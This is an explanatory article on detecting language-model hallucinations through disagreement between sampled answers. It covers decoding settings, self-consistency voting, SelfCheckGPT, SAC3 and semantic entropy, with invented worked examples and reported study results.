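# Sampling Disagreement as a Sign of Hallucination, and What Deterministic Decoding Removes

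## How a language model produces an answer, and what counts as a warning sign

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one step at a time. Each step usually involves some chance, so the same model can give different answers when asked the same question twice. Researchers use this variation to find errors. If the answers to a repeated question disagree, the model probably has no firm basis for any of them. Operators can also remove the chance, so that a question always gets the same answer. This makes a system easier to test, but it also removes the variation that researchers use to find errors.

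### From tokens to answers

Models divide text into **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Given the text so far, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into positive probabilities that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The resulting **next-token distribution** gives the probability that each token comes next.

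Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes that the model's list of token probabilities contains no "best word", and that choosing one is a separate decision with its own rules. Aboulalaâ compares the usual rule, **sampling**, to throwing a dart at a line of length 1. Each token covers a stretch of the line as long as its probability, the dart is equally likely to land anywhere, and the token it hits is added to the text. A token with probability 0.45 may cover the longest stretch, but the dart still lands somewhere else 55% of the time. The model then computes a new distribution from the extended text, and the process repeats until the dart hits a special token that ends the answer.

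The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. An answer of ten tokens with probability 0.45 each has probability of about 0.0003. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt make up the **answer distribution**.

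Because the products shrink so fast, researchers mostly work with the **log-probability**, the logarithm of the probability of a token or an answer, which turns the product into a sum. A probability of 1 has log-probability 0, and smaller probabilities have more negative ones, such as about −0.03 for 0.97 and −0.92 for 0.40 in natural logarithms. A long answer scores lower than a short one merely because it has more tokens, so many methods divide the sum by the number of tokens. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) remark in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this correction often works in practice but has little theory behind it.

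**Entropy** measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the average of the outcomes' negative log-probabilities, weighted by their probabilities. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and greatest when all outcomes are equally probable.

### Temperature, top-p and greedy decoding

Whoever runs a model can reshape the next-token distribution before the dart flies. The commonest control is **temperature**, a number *T* that divides every logit before softmax:

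$$p_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here *z* is a token's logit, *v* is the token in question, and *u* runs over the whole vocabulary. The formula is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so they add up to 1.

In an invented example, question A asks what year a small-town theatre opened. Each year is a single token, and the model gives 1911 a probability of 0.40, 1912 a probability of 0.30, 1909 a probability of 0.20 and 1921 a probability of 0.10. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, and at 2 they become 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16. The order of the years stays the same, but how often a user would see each one changes. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, say that changing the temperature in effect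 changes the language model. This makes it harder to judge a model's uncertainty from the variation in its answers, because that variation depends on both the model and the temperature.

Sampling with temperature leaves every token some chance of being chosen, even an absurd one. Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over an answer of 500 tokens, sampling is then almost certain to pick at least one, and the model bases the rest of the answer on that mistake. **Top-p sampling**, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, removes the least likely tokens. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, then rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. (Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens instead.) With *p* at 0.9, Question A loses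 the year 1921 and keeps the other three. If one token has a probability of 0.97, the same setting keeps only that token, so sampling returns it every time.

**Greedy decoding** takes the most probable token at each step instead of sampling at random. Engineers also call it temperature 0, because the temperature formula approaches it as *T* goes to zero. In principle it gives the same answer every time, though answers from real servers can still vary for other reasons. It does not always give the most probable answer. Suppose one first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, while another first token has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first token and ends with an answer of probability 0.30, although the other token leads to an answer of probability 0.36.

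Studies of error detection tend to test whether the greedy answer is right. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains that they do this because the greedy answer represents the model's best choice and others can reproduce it. Sampling is then used to check an answer that was generated without sampling.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how much sampling changes a model's answers. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave three open models 240 arithmetic and variable-tracking problems. Mixtral-8x7B got 30.4% right with greedy decoding and 30.3% at temperature 1, while Qwen2.5-3B got 11.7% and 12.1%. Only OLMoE-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, did worse at temperature 1, falling from 5.8% to 3.8%. Grover calls the first two models stable, but measured consistency by how much total accuracy varied between runs. Total accuracy can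 stay the same even when the answers to individual problems change, and those individual changes are what could serve as a warning sign.

Users of commercial systems often can't control the sampling settings. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature, top-p and top-k if a request contains them. OpenAI warns in *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, that models may not support every setting, particularly newer reasoning models. Most research on disagreement uses open models, which anyone can download and whose probabilities anyone can read. Tan and colleagues, for instance, counted errors in models of 1 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

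### Hallucination, confabulation and repeated error

The probabilities describe how text tends to continue, and no step so far checks whether the text is true. A high probability means, in Aboulalaâ's phrase, "typical, not correct".

A **hallucination** is output that looks credible but is false, or that departs from a source the model was supposed to follow. *HAD* (2025), a paper on models that detect such output, uses roughly this definition, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations more briefly as plausible falsehoods. There is no settled definition. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the competing definitions into one, an inaccurate internal model of the world that shows in the output, partly so that every test has to state which "world" it checks answers against. Tan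 and colleagues avoid the term and write "error detection". The choice makes little difference for short factual questions, where a hallucination is a plausible wrong answer.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a **confabulation** as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that another random draw would probably have produced a different one. Some critics dislike the word. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, when only the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of draws) changes.

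Kalai and colleagues report a purer case. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model of about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

A **repeated error** is a wrong answer that the model gives in all or nearly all samples. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish these errors from confabulations because they expect a different cause, such as a common misconception in the training text. Tan and colleagues call them self-consistent errors. To identify them, they drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and counted a wrong greedy answer as self-consistent only if all 15 samples had the same meaning as that answer.

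Both definitions depend on the phrase "meant the same." Herbold and Lemmerich give the example of a model that answers "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" on one draw and "It is Edinburgh" on another. These answers differ only in wording, whereas "Glasgow" would differ in meaning. **Disagreement**, the warning sign here, is a difference in meaning between answers sampled from one model for the same prompt.

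### Why models guess, and what calibration promises

A language model gets its probabilities from two stages of training. The first produces a **base model**, which has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The second, **post-training**, turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions or a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers.

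Kalai and colleagues argue that both stages of training encourage guessing. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from a text that states it, and many appear in the training text just once. By their analysis, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with a 0.40 chance of being right earns 0.4 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance.

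A guess would do less harm if its probability could be trusted. **Calibration** is the match between confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues borrow the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample many answers to each question and use the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions with 70% confidence.

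Calibration describes a model's probabilities over a large set of questions and guarantees nothing about any one of them. A perfectly calibrated model can still often be wrong. On questions like the one about the theatre, it assigns a probability of 0.40 to its leading year, and that year is wrong six times in ten.

### Three questions with one fluent answer each

We can add two more invented questions to the first, again treating each answer as one token. Question B asks for the year of a famous event. The model gives the right year a probability of 0.97 and another year 0.03. Question C asks for a year that popular accounts usually get wrong, and the model gives the wrong year 0.97 and another year 0.03.

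| Question | Probabilities at temperature 1 | Greedy answer | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (a guess) | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | The year at 0.40, usually wrong on questions of this kind | 70% |
| B (known) | 0.97 for the right year, 0.03 for another | Right | 6% |
| C (a repeated error) | 0.97 for a wrong year, 0.03 for another | Wrong | 6% |

Greedy decoding answers each question with a single year, in the same confident form, so a reader who sees only the three answers cannot tell which are reliable. Asking each question a second time, with sampling, will more often than not produce a different year for A. Sampling cannot distinguish B from C, because their distributions have the same shape and entropy. Even a calibrated model will produce some answers like C, since it will be wrong on about three of every hundred questions on which it is 97% confident.

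Even in this simple case, lower temperatures make more errors look like repeated ones. At temperature 1, the wrong year in C would appear in all 15 samples of the test that Tan and colleagues used only about 63% of the time. At their temperature of 0.5, its probability in each sample rises to 0.999, so it would appear in all 15 about 99% of the time.

To compare methods of detection, researchers need a measure of how well a suspicion score sorts wrong answers from right ones. The usual one is **AUROC**, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a detector has scored five answers:

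| Suspicion score | The answer is |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | wrong |
| 0.6 | right |
| 0.4 | wrong |
| 0.2 | right |
| 0.1 | right |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers with each of the three right ones gives six pairs. The detector ranks five of them correctly and fails on one, where it scores the right answer as more suspect (0.6) than the wrong one (0.4). Its AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1, and random guessing would have 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an operator can't use it to choose the score at which to start rejecting answers.

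If the last column of the table of questions serves as a suspicion score, and the greedy answer to A is wrong, the detector correctly ranks A above B. C and B tie, which counts as half a success, so the AUROC over the two pairs is 0.75. The detector is perfect at detecting the guess and useless at detecting the repeated error, so 0.75 doesn't show that it is fairly good at detecting errors in general. With a different mixture of the two kinds of error, the AUROC could fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

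Real models make both kinds of mistake, in unknown proportion. How well does disagreement predict their errors? And what do users and automated monitors lose when a system gives only one fixed answer to each question, so that its answers to Question A and Question B look exactly alike?

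## Self-consistency and SelfCheckGPT: agreement between sampled answers

Asking a model the same question many times can improve its answer and show how far to trust it. Self-consistency was introduced to improve answers, and researchers soon used it to score confidence as well. SelfCheckGPT only looks for errors and doesn't change the answer.

### Voting over reasoning paths

Models solve many problems better if the prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps, a technique called **chain-of-thought prompting**. Early work combined it with greedy decoding, so one slip in the single chain of steps could ruin the answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced the single chain with a vote and called the method **self-consistency**. A program samples several reasoning paths for one question, extracts the final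 answer from each (usually whatever follows "The answer is"), and returns the most common one:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here *m* is the number of paths, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the final answer of path *i*, and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if that answer is *a* and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a majority vote, although the winning answer only needs more votes than any other.

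One example in the self-consistency paper is a word problem about the distance between two stops on Henry's 60-mile bike ride. He makes the first stop after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, so the correct answer is 25 miles. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled reasoning paths used different arithmetic, and both reached 25.

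A vote among sampled answers can beat greedy decoding because many paths may lead to the same answer. Suppose the likeliest single path has a probability of 0.20 and ends in 40, while eight other paths, each with a probability of 0.08, end in 25. Greedy decoding can easily follow the first path. Each sample has a 0.64 probability of ending in 25, so 25 wins almost any vote.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting over 40 paths raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, LaMDA-137B from 17.1% to 27.7%, and UL2-20B from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that 5 or 10 paths bring most of the gain. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its path, adjusted for length, and got almost the same result on PaLM-540B (74.1%). *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) later tested seven weighting methods on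 six open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, two of them both with and without a reasoning mode. No weighting method beat the plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and test set after correction for the number of comparisons.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a vote can recover the right answer even if only 30% of the samples contain it, as long as the wrong samples are scattered across different answers. If the wrong samples agree with each other, voting can lower accuracy. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a vote over 15 samples is right only about 21% of the time, and more samples lower that further.

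This happens often on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports results for small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. According to Althoubi's summary, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for another.

Wrong answers agree more often when a model reasons. Althoubi switched the reasoning mode of Qwen3-32B on and off, without changing the model's parameters, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem in MATH-500 (a set of 500 mathematics problems) were identical. The rate was 49% with reasoning and 30% without. Voting over eight samples instead of using one still removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500, both for models that reasoned and for models that did not. The reasoning models' errors were more uniform, but these models had fewer problems on which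 most samples were wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

### The majority's share as a confidence score

Wang and colleagues noticed that on GSM8K, accuracy rose with the share of sampled paths that agreed with the winning answer, and they proposed this share as an estimate of uncertainty. Using the samples to estimate uncertainty can fail even where using them to vote does no harm, as with the three questions about years. Each of those answers is a single token, so with enough samples the vote picks the year that greedy decoding would have given anyway.

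| Question | Winner of the vote | Majority's share | Effect of the vote | Effect of trusting the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (a guess) | The year at 0.40 | About 40% | None | A useful warning |
| B (known) | The right year | About 97% | None | Justified trust |
| C (a repeated error) | The wrong year | About 97% | None | Misplaced trust |

On question C, the extra samples only waste compute if the user just wants an answer, but they leave a user who reads the 97% as confidence worse off than before, because the number gives that user a reason to believe a wrong answer.

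*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that the share of samples giving the majority answer tracked correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset, though it states that this share is not a probability of being right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a weaker link on harder questions. Ding analysed 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate course had drawn from three OpenAI models, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The rank correlation between the majority answer's share and whether that answer was correct ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59.

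The model whose samples agreed most often was also the one whose agreement was the least reliable sign of a correct answer. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. At the same level of agreement on the same questions, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was wrong in 36% of cases. These figures are less exact than the sample size suggests, because the members of the course wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and one prompt. Both models were right on 48% of the questions, but on average 89% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the majority answer, compared with 82% for the mini.

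Multiple-choice questions can also produce agreement that has nothing to do with knowledge. With four options, some option must get at least a quarter of the votes, even if the model guesses at random. A model may also favour an option because of its place in the list. Althoubi reports that when Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%.

### SelfCheckGPT: checking one sentence at a time

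Voting needs short final answers that a program can match, so it doesn't work for a biography or a report. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) instead checks individual sentences. The model first writes a main response at temperature 0, then several more responses to the same prompt at temperature 1 (the experiments used 20). A second program takes each sentence of the main response, measures how well each sample supports it, and averages the results. In most variants the score runs from 0, for a sentence that all samples support, to 1, for a sentence that none supports. The method needs no database of facts and no access to the model's probabilities.

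Suppose a model writes a short history of the theatre in question A, and the main response gives 1911 as the opening year. About 8 of 20 samples would agree with that year, so the sentence would score around 0.6. A sentence with the wrong year from question C would score about 0.03 and be treated as reliable.

Manakul and colleagues tried five ways to measure how well the samples support a sentence in the main response. The BERTScore variant uses a small language model to score how similar the sentence is to its closest match in each sample. The question-answering variant generates multiple-choice questions from the sentence and counts how often the main response and a sample lead to different answers. The *n*-gram variant counts words or short word sequences across all the responses and treats the sentence as suspect if it contains a rare one.

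The fourth variant uses **natural language inference**, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" class). A classifier compares the sentence *r* with each sample *S*. The score leaves out the neutral class and weighs only contradiction against implication:

$$P(\text{contradict} \mid r, S) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}}$$

where *z<sub>c</sub>* and *z<sub>e</sub>* are the classifier's logits for contradiction and implication. The fifth variant asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.

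To build a test set, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) write 238 Wikipedia-style passages about subjects from WikiBio, a collection of biographical articles. They labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found that 27% were accurate, 33% contained some false information, and 40% were entirely made up.

Their main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, or **AUC-PR**. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the detector flags. AUC-PR summarises precision over all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common errors are. A random detector scores 73 out of 100 here because 73% of the sentences are false. The second column of numbers below measures how well each method finds the accurate sentences instead. The last column gives the correlation with human ratings of whole passages, multiplied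 by 100.

| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Rating passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average log-probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 58.2 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 61.1 |
| Single-word counts | 85.6 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| Natural language inference | 92.5 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
| Prompted judge (GPT-3.5) | 93.4 | 67.1 | 78.3 |

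These 2023 results showed that sampled text alone could reveal many errors, but they came from a model that put false information into almost three-quarters of its sentences. Mostly accurate passages are harder to check. When Manakul and colleagues excluded completely false passages and looked only for entirely made-up sentences, the judge scored 53.2, against 29.7 for chance. It scored 65.3 when it compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of with samples.

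The judge also takes a lot of compute. Passages in this set average eight sentences, so checking one against 20 samples takes about 160 calls to the judge. Four samples did nearly as well, with a passage correlation of 76.5. Manakul and colleagues considered the inference classifier the more practical choice.

### Changing the question as well as the random draw

Some repeated errors depend on the wording of the question. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the prime number 3691. GPT-3.5 repeatedly answered that it was not prime and gave false divisors such as 7 and 13. When asked whether the only factors of 3691 were itself and one, the model answered yes. Rewording the question exposed an error that resampling the original would not have.

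SAC3 tests whether a model's answers stay consistent when a question is rephrased. A model writes ten paraphrases of the question, a second prompt checks that each means the same as the original, and the target model answers each paraphrase once. A further prompt compares each new question-answer pair with the original pair. The comparison includes the questions because "no" to "Is it prime?" agrees with "yes" to "Does it have other factors?". The suspicion score is the share of new pairs that disagree with the original. Because the prompt changes, answers can disagree even under greedy decoding.

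On 500 questions about prime numbers, plain resampling of GPT-3.5 reached an AUROC of 0.659 and paraphrasing reached 0.994. On 500 questions about whether a US senator with a given state and college had ever existed, the figures were 0.561 and 0.997. Both sets were unusually easy for paraphrasing because the right answer was always "yes" for primes and "no" for senators, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the wrong answers themselves. A model that answered "yes" to every reworded question about primes would make the detector look perfect, even if the model could not tell which numbers were prime.

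Their tests on open questions, with wrong answers that GPT-3.5 had really produced, are better evidence. There, paraphrasing raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813 on questions from HotpotQA and from 0.705 to 0.772 on questions from Natural Questions, with 250 examples in each set. (SAC3 can also consult a second model, which brings in disagreement between models.)

Paraphrasing a question can't expose an error that the model repeats however the question is worded. If most popular accounts get a date wrong, the model would probably repeat the wrong date in this way. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found a related limit in several common detectors across 16 models. Their scores corresponded more closely to whether an answer stayed the same when the prompt changed than to whether it was correct.

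### Later tests in mathematics and other languages

Researchers still use SelfCheckGPT and SAC3 as baselines for new detectors, as in *Consistency Is the Key* (2025). In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran SelfCheckGPT with 15 samples on four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They report macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to catching wrong answers and recognising right ones. Scores ranged from 69 to 76 on TriviaQA, but only from 51 to 60 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Guessing by coin flip would score 50 if right and wrong answers were equally common.

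SelfCheckGPT works less well on mathematics. In *SelfCheck-Eval*, Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write five solutions to each of 998 AIME problems, then checked one solution per problem using the others as samples. They conclude that existing methods detect wrong solutions well but fail to recognise right ones. This overstates how well the methods detect wrong solutions, because 861 of the 998 solutions were wrong, so a random detector would have an AUC-PR of about 86 for wrong solutions and 14 for right ones. SelfCheckGPT's single-word counts scored 85.7 and 14.9, no better than chance, and its inference variant scored only slightly higher, at 87.6 and 17.5. The samples were more useful to the prompted judge, which scored 95.7 and 57.0 with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

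One likely reason is that these methods compared whole solutions. Two correct solutions to a competition problem may share few sentences, while a wrong solution may match a correct one until the last line. Self-consistency avoids this problem by comparing only the final answers.

Models know less in languages with little training text, so these languages provide another test. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, put the same questions to four Mistral and Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. One of their detectors was the *n*-gram variant of SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples. On questions about the capitals of places, many of them obscure counties, average accuracy fell from 77% in English to 28% in Bengali and 26% in Urdu. The detector's AUROC changed far less, by about 0.08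 for Bengali and 0.07 for Urdu, as calculated from the published ratios. Some changes were larger, such as about 0.20 for Llama-8B on Bengali questions about which country a place is in.

Part of the fall in accuracy came from the grading, which looked for the reference answer inside the response and rejected some correct answers over spelling. The main finding is still encouraging, since disagreement kept most of its power to rank answers. Users of those languages may still be less safe, because when the model is less accurate, more of the answers that pass an equally good detector are wrong. For example, suppose a detector flags 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones in every language. If the model is right 77% of the time, about 11% of the answers that pass are wrong. If it is right 28% of the time, about 52% of them are wrong.

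### When disagreement is not a sign of error

Some questions have many right answers. Asked to name a river in France, a model might answer the Loire, the Seine, the Rhône and the Garonne equally often. Every answer is right, but the most common one makes up only about 25% of the samples. Wang and colleagues limited self-consistency to questions with a fixed set of answers, and grouping answers by meaning does not help, because the rivers are different. SelfCheckGPT's result depends on the variant. "The Seine is a river in France" neither contradicts nor supports "The Loire is a river in France", so a variant that checks for contradiction would not count it as evidence of error, but the prompted judge, which checks for support, would.

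Samples can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. The capital of Georgia is Atlanta if the user means the American state and Tbilisi if the user means the country. If the samples split between the two, it is useful to ask which Georgia the user means. Unanimous samples would be no safer, since they may all assume the meaning the user did not intend. Paraphrasing the question can add to the disagreement if one version specifies "the country of Georgia" and the others do not.

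In long texts, omissions can count as disagreement. Suppose the main history of the theatre mentions that its first production was *Hamlet*. Three of the 20 samples also mention this, and the other 17 omit it without contradicting it. The prompted judge should answer that those 17 do not support the sentence, so the sentence scores 0.85, the same as if 17 samples had named a different play. Single-word counts would also flag "Hamlet" as rare.

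The inference variant behaves less predictably. If the classifier gives a sample 98% for neutral (the sample neither confirms nor denies the claim), 1.5% for contradiction and 0.5% for implication, the formula discards the 98% and returns 0.75. Swapping the two small numbers changes the result to 0.25, although the neutral probability is still 98%. Only the question-answering variant has a component meant for this case. It estimates whether a sample contains enough information to answer the question and adjusts for samples that do not.

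Methods that compare sets of claims also penalise omission. The self-consistency detector in *HalluScan* (2026) splits each response into claims, then divides the number of claims two responses share by the number of distinct claims across both. Two responses with the same four claims have an agreement of 1. If one of them drops a claim, agreement falls to 3/4, and if it replaces that claim with a contradictory one, agreement falls to 3/5. A short but faithful response can therefore score lower than a long one with an error.

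Omission is still weak evidence, because a model may leave out a detail more often when it has little basis for it. The success of single-word counts on the WikiBio passages fits this idea, since words that appeared in few samples tended to belong to false sentences. But a true detail can also appear in few samples because most short histories have no room for it. Asking directly what the theatre's first production was, and sampling the answers, would separate the two cases better, because each sample would then have to include either a play's title or a statement that the model has no answer.

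## Semantic entropy: measuring disagreement in meaning

Self-consistency needs answers short enough for a program to match, and it keeps only the winner's share of the vote. A winner with half of the samples gets the same score whether the other half agree on one rival answer or scatter evenly over five. **Semantic entropy** deals with both limits. It groups sampled answers by meaning, so it can handle full sentences, and then computes the entropy of all the groups, which is 0.69 with one rival and 1.50 with five. (All entropies here are in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.)

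### Why entropy over wording misleads

Entropy over exact wording treats every phrasing as a separate outcome. Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced semantic entropy in 2023, show why this is a problem, using a question about the capital of France. One model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Another answers "Paris" with 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over wording is 0.94 for both models, although the second names Paris 90% of the time. Combining the probabilities of the two Paris answers lowers the second model's entropy to 0.33 and leaves the first at 0.94.

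Long answers make the problem worse, because a sentence can be phrased in more ways than a name. A model that always names Paris, but in ten equally probable wordings, has an entropy over wording of 2.30. On question A, where the model is guessing between four years, the entropy is only 1.28. A detector based on wording would therefore rate the known fact as more likely to be a hallucination than the guess.

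Farquhar and colleagues found real cases of this in LLaMA 2 Chat 70B. When asked which sector of construction covers refineries and power plants, the model named the industrial sector in several phrasings. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, it named a new function in one sample after another. The reference answer was lipid transfer. Entropy over wording flagged both questions, while semantic entropy flagged only the second.

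### The algorithm

A program first samples several answers to the same question from the same model, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at temperature 1, with top-p 0.9 and top-k 50.

The program then sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each **entails** the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so these answers go into separate groups. To test for entailment, the program uses an entailment model, which can be a small classifier like the one in SelfCheckGPT or a general language model with a suitable prompt. The model's input includes the question as well as the two answers, because an answer like "Paris" isn't a claim on its own.

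The program takes the answers in order and saves work by comparing each one with only the first member of each existing group. If meaning were clear-cut, any member could represent the rest of its group. An answer that matches joins that group, and an answer that matches none starts a new one. Ten answers that all agree need nine comparisons, and ten that all differ need 45.

The probability of a group *c*, given the question *x*, is the sum of the probabilities of the answers *s* in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

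$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad H(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

No program can list every answer a model might give, so the sums cover only the sampled answers, and the program rescales the groups' probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling also corrects for the length adjustment, which can make the probabilities add up to more than 1.

**Discrete semantic entropy** replaces each group's probability with its share of the samples. If four of ten answers fall into a group, its probability counts as 0.4. This version needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on models whose log-probabilities are private, as GPT-4's were when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments. They found that the discrete version performed about as well as the full one on the open models.

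In a blog post, Farquhar and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating a single answer, and suggest that about five samples are enough.

### The three questions again

Suppose ten samples of question A split in exact proportion to the model's probabilities:

| Year | Samples | Share *p* | −*p* log *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
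| 1912 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1909 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1921 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.28 |

The semantic entropy is 1.28, on a scale from 0, if all ten samples agree, to 2.30, if all ten differ. Ten real samples would rarely match the underlying distribution this exactly. Over many sets of ten, the discrete version would average about 1.11 for question A, because small samples often miss the rarer years and so look more concentrated than the distribution.

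The answers to questions B and C both split 0.97 to 0.03, so both questions have an entropy of 0.13, although the model is wrong on C. Ten samples all agree about 74% of the time, so the discrete version would usually be exactly 0 for each question. *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes the same objection, using an example in which five samples share one wrong answer.

The result also depends on the grouping. If the entailment model wrongly treats 1911 and 1912 as the same answer, question A's groups become 7, 2 and 1, and its entropy falls from 1.28 to 0.80. The opposite mistake can make a known fact look doubtful. Suppose all ten samples for question B are right, but six give only the year and four give the full date. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so a strict two-way test makes two groups, with an entropy of 0.67 instead of 0. Together, the two mistakes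 would give the guess and the known fact similar entropies, 0.80 and 0.67.

Farquhar and colleagues report one case in which the program wrongly separated answers and one in which it wrongly merged them. When asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these into separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. For a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames, the program grouped "brain" with "central nervous system", although only "brain" is correct. Whether a difference matters depends on what the user wanted to know, so no fixed rule for grouping will suit every question.

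### From the first version to the Nature study

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open base models, at sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage. Counting the groups alone worked nearly as well on TriviaQA (0.79) but less well on CoQA (0.66). On TriviaQA, ten samples contained an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

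On 300 hand-labelled examples from each dataset, the entailment classifier was right about 93% of the time for TriviaQA and 95% for CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5, however, its accuracy fell to 61%, because many of the answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage. Detection worked best at a temperature of 0.5, which gave some variety without spoiling the answers.

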